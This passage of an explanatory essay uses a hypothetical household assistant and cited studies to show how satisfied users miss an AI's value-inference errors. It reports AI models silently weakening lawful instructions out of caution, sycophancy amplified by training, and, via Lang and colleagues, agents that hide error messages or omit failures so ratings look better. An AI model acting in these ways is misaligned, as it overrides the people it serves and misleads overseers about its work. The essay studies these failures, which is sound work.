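Someone could eventually recognize the rotten joists or the old cable as a bad result. But the assistant can also produce a good result that is much worse than another it could have produced.

The Brandts' cellar lets in water in wet winters, so in August the assistant has a pump fitted for £1,200. The cellar stops flooding, and Ruth and Tomas are pleased. Nobody tells them that a drain along the outside wall would have kept the water out altogether for £1,450. Installing it would have meant two weeks of mud at the back door, but Tomas would have gained a workshop for the months when he has little work.

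Suppose that Ruth and Tomas, if fully informed, would give the pump 65 out of 100 and the drain 90, and that they accept any repair plan worth 60 or more. The loss is

V(best option the assistant could have found) − V(option it chose),

where V is an option's value according to the principal's reflective preferences. Here it is 90 − 65 = 25. The Brandts complain only if a plan falls below 60, so they would react in much the same way to a plan worth 61 as to one worth 90. Waiting doesn't help either. The pump could run perfectly for ten years without giving them any reason to think of a drain.

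A missed improvement counts as a loss here only if the AI could have found it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain. Somebody who didn't know about that technique would have seen only a modest improvement. But the other 85% is a loss only if the agents could have found it, and perhaps they couldn't have.

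### Worse deals that nobody noticed

Repeating a task is one way to measure a missed opportunity. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did this with a market for second-hand goods. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an AI agent bargained for each of them with no human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

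For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced.

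Participants then ranked the results of all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Some of the 11 may have liked the things their Haiku agent bought, so a worse price may not always have been a worse result for them. But the owner of the bicycle could have had $27 more, and would have had no way to know that without the other market.

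In contrast, one participant couldn't miss his agent's mistake, because it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can be equally poor at judging how a familiar job would have gone if they had done it differently. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that they completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. METR (2026) put their average overestimate of the time saved at 40 percentage points. The developers knew how long each task had taken but never saw the same task done the other way.

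The slowdown did not reappear in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and which METR (2026) reported in February. Ten of the original developers took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because the people who expected most from AI were declining to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. As people come to depend on AI, they become less willing to work without it, which makes its effect harder to measure.

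Even an accurate measure of speed would not show whether people were doing the most valuable work. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May, the median respondent estimated a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR had expected such a gap because AI can draw people towards tasks it makes easy. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. The estimates are all self-reported, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

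### Searching too little or ranking wrongly

The assistant may have failed to choose the drain for two reasons. It may have had a capability failure, stopping after three quotes, all for pumps, when it would have chosen the drain had it known about it. Or it may have made a value-inference error, rejecting a quote for the drain because it believed the Brandts would rather avoid mud than gain a workshop.

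A list of the quotes the assistant considered doesn't show whether it searched too little or misunderstood what the family wants. If it wrongly believes the family can't stand mud, it may never ask for a quote that involves digging. Its search would then look too short, even though the cause was the wrong belief.

A better test is to change one thing at a time and run the decision again. In one run, the tester adds the drain to the options, with correct information about its cost and effects. In another, the tester tells the assistant how the Brandts weigh a workshop against two weeks of mud, but doesn't let it get more quotes than before. In a third, the tester makes both changes.

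| What went wrong | Given the drain as an option | Told the family's priorities | Given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It searched too little | Drain | Pump | Drain |
| It ranked the options wrongly | Pump | Drain | Drain |
| Both | Pump | Pump | Drain |

If it still chooses the pump when given both, the cause is something else, such as a slip. The tester should hide the drain among several new options, some of them poor, because a single late addition would look like a hint. The tester should also repeat each run, since a model's choices vary. Ruth can't run this test herself, because she would already have to know about the drain. A company could run it with volunteers whose priorities it has already established.

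Existing studies give some evidence of both causes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, which suggests they searched too little. They also preferred their own output to better human work. More searching wouldn't have corrected that preference, because they already had the better option. They may have misunderstood what Epoch wanted, or understood it but judged poorly whether the work achieved it.

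A case from an earlier round of the same tests looks more like a misunderstanding. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. A human designer given the same task produced a clean, simple one, and the difference was obvious with the two side by side. Epoch has also dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests and partly automated it, because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on its first try. That is sensible, but people have less reason to ask a designer for a better chart once a model's charts are acceptable.

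Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars in credits and computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected them. Both agents stopped with less than half of one budget spent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents misjudged these promising options, but the mistake was about the facts, not about anybody's values. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the papers, may have favoured their own approach.

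### Whether a missed option is a harm

On one view, the Brandts have no grounds for complaint. Their cellar no longer floods, the work cost less than their limit, and without the assistant they would probably have hired the first plumber who answered the phone. They were also willing to accept any plan worth 60. Almost every decision has a better alternative, so if missing it counted as harm, even an excellent adviser would harm clients nearly every day.

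On the opposing view, a missed gain can be larger than any damage the family would notice. Suppose the assistant keeps £20,000 for Jonas's education in an account that pays 3% a year and allows withdrawals at any time. It assumes his parents want access to the money, but they would never touch it before he turns eighteen. An equally safe account pays 4.5% a year if the money is locked away for nine years. After nine years, Jonas has about £26,100 instead of £29,700. The balance rises every year, but the missed £3,600 is more than the £2,500 insurance bill his parents dread.

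The difference could be much larger when the stakes are higher. If a health service's assistant chose a screening programme that saved 1,000 lives a year when another on the same budget would have saved 3,000, the service would probably report a success.

The first view compares the pump with having no assistant, which makes it a gain, and the second compares it with what a more careful assistant would have done, which makes it a loss. People usually hold a paid adviser to the second standard, at least when the decision is important, and Jonas's parents would be right to feel let down about the savings account. The Brandts' willingness to accept a plan worth 60 is also a weak defence, because they would not have accepted the pump if they had known about the drain. For a minor repair, the first view seems reasonable, but then the loss is tolerable because the result is good enough, not because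 the family can correct the assistant.

### Why more options may not help

If the assistant had shown Ruth three plans for the cellar, she might have picked the drain herself. But the assistant would choose the three plans using its own ranking, and if it believed the family couldn't stand mud, it would probably offer three kinds of pump.

Longer lists aren't always more varied, either. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without a reasoning step produced similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, so even if a varied list included the drain, Ruth might choose a pump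 because she has heard of pumps.

A second assistant working independently might call different firms, which would help if the first had searched too little. But if it read the same instructions and family messages, it could easily reach the same wrong conclusion about mud. Ruth would then learn little from their agreement, as with two similar advisers on the wiring. The second assistant would be more useful if it first asked the couple its own questions about what they wanted.

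The assistant could also occasionally search exhaustively, considering every method and every local firm for a single decision. Comparing the result with its usual choice would show roughly how much its ordinary searches miss. But if its ranking is wrong, it would find the drain, score it lower because of the mud, and conclude that it had missed almost nothing. Searching further could even lead to a worse choice. The assistant might find a sealant that makes no mess and rank it first, although the Brandts would give it only 50 because it lasts two winters. They might at least notice, since 50 is below 60.

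These remedies can all produce more options without correcting how the options are ranked. Correcting the ranking requires new information about what the principal wants. Evans found that AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. But a fairly small model trained on those ratings outperformed leading models by up to 27% and roughly matched the consistency of human peer reviewers.

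The Brandts' assistant could learn in a similar way by asking about options it had rejected. For the cellar, it might write in the Sunday summary that a drain would have given Tomas a workshop but meant two weeks of mud, which it assumed the family would rather avoid. Ruth could correct that assumption in a few seconds without knowing anything about drains, and her answer would come in time if the assistant asked before ordering the pump. But the assistant can ask only about assumptions it recognises as uncertain. It also makes 40 decisions a week, so it would have to pick the few that seemed most important to the family, and it might misjudge which those are.

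## Satisfaction as evidence that the assistant understood

On most Sundays Ruth and Tomas have no objections. The bills are lower, the cellar is dry, and they like their assistant. They might naturally conclude that it understands what they want.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Each time the Brandts are satisfied, they should multiply the odds that the assistant has read them correctly by

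P(satisfied | correct reading) / P(satisfied | wrong reading).

Suppose the family is satisfied 95% of the time when the assistant reads them correctly and 80% of the time when it doesn't, since a wrong reading can still produce a working pump or a cheaper policy. The likelihood ratio for satisfaction is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If Ruth was 70% confident beforehand, a satisfied week should raise her confidence to only 73%. A complaint is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, and would lower her confidence from 70% to 37%.

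A long run of satisfied weeks may not help either. If each week were an independent test, ten satisfied weeks would raise Ruth's confidence to 93%. But she doesn't know what an excess is and still won't next week, so suppose a wrong belief either displeases the family in the first week or never does. The nine later weeks then add no evidence, and her confidence should stay at 73%.

### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

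Satisfaction matters even more when an AI learns from it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an AI learns through reinforcement learning from human feedback when its raters see only part of what it does.

1. The AI's actions produce a sequence of states, s. The *return*, G(s), is how good that sequence really is by the person's own values.
2. The person sees only some observations, o, such as a log file or a Sunday summary, and forms a belief, B(s | o), about what happened.
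3. Asked to compare two sequences, the person tends to choose the one with the higher expected return according to that belief. The probability of choosing o over o′ is σ(β × (expected return given o − expected return given o′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the person chooses.
4. The training method wrongly assumes that the person saw everything.

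If each state always produces the same observation, the AI learns the *apparent return*, G_obs(s), which is the average return of everything the person thinks might have happened, given what they observe of s. Training then favours policies with a high average apparent return, J_obs, but the person wants a high average true return, J.

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and its *underestimation error* is max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, E⁺ and E⁻, to define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy. *Deceptive inflation* means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so the policy looks better partly because the person overrates it more. *Overjustification* means that E⁻ and J are both lower, so the policy corrects an unfairly low impression but achieves less real value. Their example is a doctoral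 student who spends a whole weekly meeting with their adviser proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that maximizes true return but not apparent return with one that maximizes apparent return but not true return. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

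Apparent value (J_obs) equals true value (J) plus overestimation (E⁺) minus underestimation (E⁻). The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ went up, which is deceptive inflation because J_obs also went up, or E⁻ went down, which is overjustification because J also went down.

### An error message that nobody sees

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on someone's computer, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets other programs use the graphics card. Success adds 10, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and the person minds a hidden failure more than a visible one, by an amount r.

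The person reads only the log, which looks the same after a hidden failure as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Let p be the probability the person gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. The apparent return of a hidden failure is then 1 − p(5 + r), while that of an open failure is −4, so hiding the failure looks better to the person whenever p is below 5/(5 + r).

Suppose r is 5, the installation works half the time, and the person puts p at 20%. The threshold is 50%, so this person is not suspicious enough.

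| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Training on this person's ratings selects the agent that hides errors, although showing them is worth 2.5 more. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with different values of p and r, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted.

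More suspicion would solve this problem but can cause another. Suppose the installation works only one time in five, so the agent should stop after the drivers. A person who puts p at 60% would give stopping an apparent value of −5, because the silent log looks like a cover-up. Trying the installation openly has a true and apparent value of −1, so training selects it even though stopping is the better choice.

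Deceptive inflation can happen without any wish to deceive. Suppose the company behind the Brandts' assistant trained it on ratings from thousands of families, who gave higher marks to summaries that mentioned no failed repairs. The assistant could sincerely conclude that families don't want to hear about failed repairs, and the Brandts' instruction not to bother them with small things would seem to confirm it. When a plumber's first attempt on the boiler fails and the second works, the assistant's summary mentions only that the boiler was repaired. The assistant would tell Ruth about the first attempt if she asked, but its belief that she doesn't want to know is a value-inference error caused by other families' satisfaction.

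The theorem describes what training would produce with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice. The experiment by Wen and colleagues provides only weak direct evidence because of its flaws. In other respects, the model's raters are idealised, since they know their own values and work out expected returns. Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

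### When ratings fit several sets of values

An AI could allow for the person's limited view if it knew exactly what they saw and what they concluded from it. Lang and colleagues proved that this is sometimes not enough. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the person's beliefs, the AI can learn the true return function only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*. The ambiguity consists of all the changes to the person's values that would average out to zero under every belief they might form. (Each change must also correspond to some way of assigning rewards to individual states.)

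In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the person thinks the two cases are equally likely and actually values each at 11. If they instead valued success with errors shown at 1 and success with errors suppressed at 21, the average would still be 11, and they would give the same ratings. An AI that inferred the values 1 and 21 would suppress errors, and no further ratings of this kind could correct it.

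Ruth reads the same summary, "boiler serviced, £85", whether the engineer spent ten minutes showing Karl the new controls or ignored him. However many summaries she rates, the assistant can't learn from her ratings how much she would value those ten minutes.

The ambiguity isn't always there. Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in four simulated cases. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the person's limited view found it in three, once by luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the person's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution for when the AI understands the visible evidence no better than the person does. During training, the system that learns to predict ratings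 should see only what the person saw, so it can't attribute the ratings to things the person never noticed. Neither method supplies the missing information about Karl and the boiler.

### How training strengthens a mild preference for agreement

People can also see everything an AI does and still reward the wrong thing. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a bias in people's ratings turns into a much larger bias in the AI's behaviour.

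In the standard idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the reward the system has learned from ratings, and β is the strength of the training. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(βr) among the original model's replies.

For example, suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its replies, and raters prefer an endorsement to a correction in 60% of comparisons. In the usual model of such choices, endorsements then earn a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If nothing else affects the reward, training with β = 1 raises the share of endorsements to 39%, and training with β = 5 raises it to 76%, so a slight preference among raters can produce a model that agrees most of the time. A model that originally endorsed the belief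 in 1% of replies would reach only 7% with β = 5, so a model that rarely endorses the belief before training has some protection.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. They contrast training on ratings with training on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. If checkable rewards produce a bias, somebody wrote the wrong test. But a bias learned from ratings may accurately reflect what raters liked, and nobody has written a test for whether the assistant understood the Brandts.

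OpenAI has described a case of this in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and launched the update because of the users' approval.

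The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and called releasing it "the wrong call". OpenAI believes several changes, including the new ratings, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, not an experiment, so nobody knows how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few testers' unease turned out to be better evidence than users' approval. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This fits the difference between complaints and satisfaction in Ruth's case.

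### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of Claude conversations, looked for three ways an assistant might disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with its own, or leading them to act against their values. The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since they could rarely see what happened afterwards. The most common severe kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

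In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. By Bayes' rule, a conversation in this sample was slightly more likely to have that potential if it had received a thumbs-up.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had occurred. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Unlike people who regret a message they sent, people who have come to believe in a conspiracy don't know that something went wrong and think the assistant helped them uncover the conspiracy. Regret was also one of the signs the researchers used to identify harm, so the method partly explains the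 low ratings in the first group.

These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and each one covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some evidence also suggests that training doesn't have to pass the bias on. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

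### Confidence that people brought with them

Satisfaction can depend more on the person than on the work. In the October 2026 study by Ma and colleagues, 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build, with an AI agent's help, a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent usually built the substitute from the same data it then used to make predictions. The resulting model appears about 90% accurate, but it is only predicting its own inputs.

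Before starting, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI with such work and how comfortable they were delegating it. Those who were more comfortable finished more confident in the result (a rank correlation, ρ, of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), and they rated themselves as more successful (0.45). But their work was not measurably more complete or valid.

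Since the researchers measured trust before the agent had done anything, the later confidence can't have come entirely from its performance. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 had a model with the circular flaw, and none of them noticed it. Two designers handed in complete work but could not explain how their models had been built. The silent-defect experiment also found high confidence among programmers who had missed a defect.

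A second exercise, without AI, suggests why. Participants reviewed an analysis containing planted flaws. More than half caught most of the flaws that were visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with the evidence. All 20 participants missed a flaw where the analysis discussed what a negative correlation would mean, even though the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero.

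The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality, and Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies. They also measured the quality of an analysis, not how well an agent understood a person's wishes. If the pattern holds for households, though, Tomas's contentment with the assistant might mostly reflect how he felt about handing over the accounts before he did so.

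### Satisfaction with wants that the assistant has changed

In the cases so far, the satisfied person has been mistaken about something. But the Brandts could also know all the facts and be satisfied because living with the assistant has changed what they want.

Suppose Ruth and Tomas used to take the children to the coast on free weekends. The assistant assumes they would rather save, moves a spare £200 a month into savings, and puts the growing balance at the top of the Sunday summary. In the first summer they feel short of money, stay at home and are a little disappointed. Two years later they look forward to seeing the balance and think of the weekends at the coast as a waste. The assistant misread them at the start, but they now do prefer to save, and they are sincerely pleased with the assistant.

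It isn't obvious whether an error remains, because Ruth's reflective preferences may have changed over the two years. Jonas, who was nine when this started, may barely remember wanting anything else. If we always judged by the earlier preferences, nobody could benefit from acquiring a new taste, but if we always judged by the later ones, an assistant could make any misreading correct by keeping it up for long enough. A more reasonable test is whether Ruth would accept the change if she knew how it came about. She might be glad that somebody had taught her to save, but she might also be dismayed to learn that she had lost two summers with her children because of a wrong guess and a well-placed number.

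*Who's in Charge?* similarly asks whether people's judgements remain true to their own deeper values, and doesn't treat a change in behaviour as disempowering in itself. The researchers found no clear case in 1.5 million conversations of an assistant displacing someone's value judgements. But they relied on people expressing regret, so they would have missed anyone whose values had changed completely, since that person would have nothing to regret.

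Experiments can at least detect short-term shifts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic AI that endorsed what they had done, and others talked to one that was not sycophantic. Compared with the others, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

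In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants' willingness to make amends fell while their satisfaction with the sycophantic AI rose, so their ratings did not reveal the problem. The study measured intentions immediately after one conversation, so the shift may not have lasted. However, the sycophantic AI was about as affirming as the commercial models they tested. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, those models' responses cleared the poster of wrongdoing in 51% of cases on average.

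The Brandts could protect themselves a little by writing down, in the assistant's first week, what they would do with a spare £200 a month, and rereading the note each year. If their answer had changed, that wouldn't prove that the assistant had made an error, since people change for good reasons. But they could discuss the change, which they would never have noticed just from being satisfied with the assistant.

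### When satisfaction is good evidence

Ruth often sleeps in the morning after a night shift. If the assistant wrongly believes that she prefers early appointments, a roofer will wake her, and she will know at once that something is wrong. Suppose she is satisfied 95% of the time when the assistant has understood her preference and only 10% of the time when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 9.5, compared with 1.19 before. If she starts out 50% confident that the assistant understood, one satisfactory booking should raise her confidence to 90%, and a second to 99%.

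Repeated bookings can test the belief, but only if the circumstances vary in a way that could expose the error. Ten bookings in weeks when Ruth works day shifts would not test it.

People also have to be able to see the outcome. When they see everything that happened, their comparisons determine the return function up to a constant, a result that Lang and colleagues take from earlier research. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best, so in principle the AI can learn exactly what to do. Showing people the consequences before they rate, as in the experiments with hindsight, brings real cases closer to this ideal.

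Seeing a result is of little use to someone who can't judge it. Tomas fits kitchens for a living, so if he examines a repaired floor and is happy with it, the assistant probably chose the right kind of repair. His satisfaction with the wiring is much weaker evidence, even though he can see the new fuse box.

Lang and colleagues also describe an exception, which they call unrealistic. A person who knew exactly how the AI chooses its actions, and reasoned perfectly about the results, could give correct feedback without observing any outcome. The Brandts can do this only for simple rules. If Ruth knew that the assistant always accepts a higher excess when the expected saving is positive, she could object to the rule without waiting for a burst pipe.

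A more specific question can also make satisfaction more informative. Ruth will probably say she is happy with the insurance whichever excess the assistant has chosen. But if it asks whether she is happy to risk a £2,500 bill in February to save £180 a year, she will say yes only if that is what she wants.

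## Small errors that add up over many delegated decisions

The errors over the rotten joists and the old cable were each worth correcting, but many of the assistant's errors are not. It slightly overrates how much Ruth and Tomas want to save money, and this affects hundreds of minor choices, such as a coach instead of a train, thinner school shirts, or an all-afternoon delivery slot. On average, each choice saves the family £2 but gives up something they would have paid £3 to keep, leaving them £1 worse off.

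Looking into one of these choices would take Ruth about ten minutes, and that time is worth more than £1 to her, so she is right to let it go. But if the assistant makes 1,000 such choices in half a year, the family loses £1,000. Correcting the belief behind them would also take about ten minutes, but Ruth can't tell from one thin shirt whether the assistant made a single poor choice or has a belief that will produce a thousand of them. Even if she notices that life has become a little less comfortable, she can't trace it to a particular decision.

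### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 spending decisions, each wrong by £1. If it is equally likely to spend too much or too little each time, the errors mostly cancel, and the net error is typically √1,000, or about £32. If it always spends £1 too much, the net error is £1,000.

Most real errors are partly random and partly one-sided. If the average error is b and individual errors vary randomly around it by about σ, the total after n decisions is roughly

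n × b ± σ√n.

The accumulated bias outgrows the random part once n exceeds (σ/b)². With a bias of 10p per decision and random variation of £1, this takes 100 decisions, or two and a half weeks at the assistant's usual pace. After 1,000 decisions the bias has cost £100, while the random part is still about £32. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, Ruth would have to examine nearly 800 decisions, which would take about 130 hours at ten minutes each.

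Value-inference errors are less likely to cancel out than errors from misreading a quote or mistyping a figure, which can be too high or too low. One wrong belief about what people want can push many decisions in the same direction. For example, an assistant that overestimates how much people value thrift will lean towards the cheap option when choosing clothes, travel and repairs.

Making an assistant more consistent can make this worse. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) examined agents that must act on the same account or support ticket across several steps. Some chose the right one at first and later switched to another. Locking in the first choice stopped the switching, but when that choice was wrong, the agent repeated the mistake in every later step. Working out the right choice again at each step could in principle avoid both problems, but the agent would have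 to ask the user too many questions. In much the same way, an assistant's settled memory of what a family wants keeps its decisions consistent but can carry an early mistake into later ones.

Some recent evidence suggests that models replace what users ask for with their own idea of what is sensible. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 42.8% of the instructions and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the models admitted substituting their own judgement in 75.4% of cases. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the changes were especially common in legal, personnel,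 healthcare and financial work, so they look more like a general belief about caution than random slips. We can't tell from these rates whether the changes all go in the same direction, or how much they would harm a user over a year.

A widely used model also repeats the same error across many people. A human adviser with odd ideas about thrift misleads a few dozen clients, and other advisers make different mistakes. If a million families used the Brandts' assistant and each lost £2,000 a year, the total would be £2 billion. Shops might then stop stocking the better shirts, and even families without the assistant would have to buy the thin ones.

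### Documents that lose content over many edits

The clearest measurements of accumulating error come from document editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested whether 19 language models could edit a document many times without damaging it. They paired each edit with its reverse so that they didn't have to write out the correct result of every edit. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a fresh session, merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 steps, on documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

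After 20 steps, the three leading models in the test (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models had lost an average of 50%. If the 25% loss were spread evenly, each step would preserve 0.75^(1/20), or 98.6%, of what it received. The 1.4% lost at each step would be easy to overlook, and the total would be an example of small errors adding up.

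Most of the damage came from a few large losses, not from small errors adding up. The models reproduced documents almost perfectly in some round trips and lost 10 to 30 points or more in a few others. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such drop in 62% of its runs.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents doing long tasks, treats steady compounding as the textbook account of how errors add up and describes exceptions, such as errors clustering at one stage of the work. Losses also didn't compound steadily over longer runs in the document test. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 steps, GPT-5.4 still preserved 59% of the content, compared with the 21% that would have been left if it had kept losing content at the average rate of its first 20 steps.

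A large, sudden loss should be easier to notice than a slow one, provided somebody checks. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, and a wrong figure in a ledger is probably harder to spot than a missing page. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents tended to make their first error early and never regained their accuracy, but each later step looked normal on its own.

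Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that giving the models a simple set of tools didn't help, but that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work. Python programs lost less than 1% on average.

In the study, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content and GPT-5.4, sixteen months newer, preserved 71.5%. The GPT-6 models, released after the study, would presumably do better still. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested one of them, GPT-6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex agent, though on single jobs rather than long chains of edits. It made every requested change in 50 easy tasks, but in eight of the 20 spreadsheets it also made the same unrequested change, making a hidden sheet visible, which may be harmless. On 50 harder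 tasks, each involving three linked files, Codex delivered a full set of valid files 49 times but never met all of a task's requirements, although the automatic checks may have rejected some acceptable work.

These are errors of execution, since the user had stated clearly what they wanted. Short tests were a poor guide to long runs, and that probably holds for value-inference errors too. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two steps (91.5% and 91.1%) but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. The Brandts therefore can't infer much from a good first fortnight about how the year will end. The method of measurement doesn't carry over, because nobody can run a year of household decisions backwards and compare the result with an original. There is also no evidence on whether value-inference errors would be rare and severe, as these were. Felling a pear tree would fit that description, but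 a lean towards thrift is a small, constant error.

### When every step is an improvement

A series of decisions can end badly even if the principal examines and approves each one. Suppose the assistant offers each week to take over one more of Ruth's small jobs, such as Jonas's school forms, Karl's prescriptions, or the messages to her sister about Christmas. Each job saves Ruth ten minutes a week, and she gladly agrees. After a year she has gained more than eight hours a week, but she no longer knows Jonas's teacher, Karl has stopped walking to the chemist, and her sister has stopped ringing. The assistant made a value-inference error by treating her 52 separate agreements as agreement to the whole arrangement, which she would have refused if the assistant had proposed it all at once.

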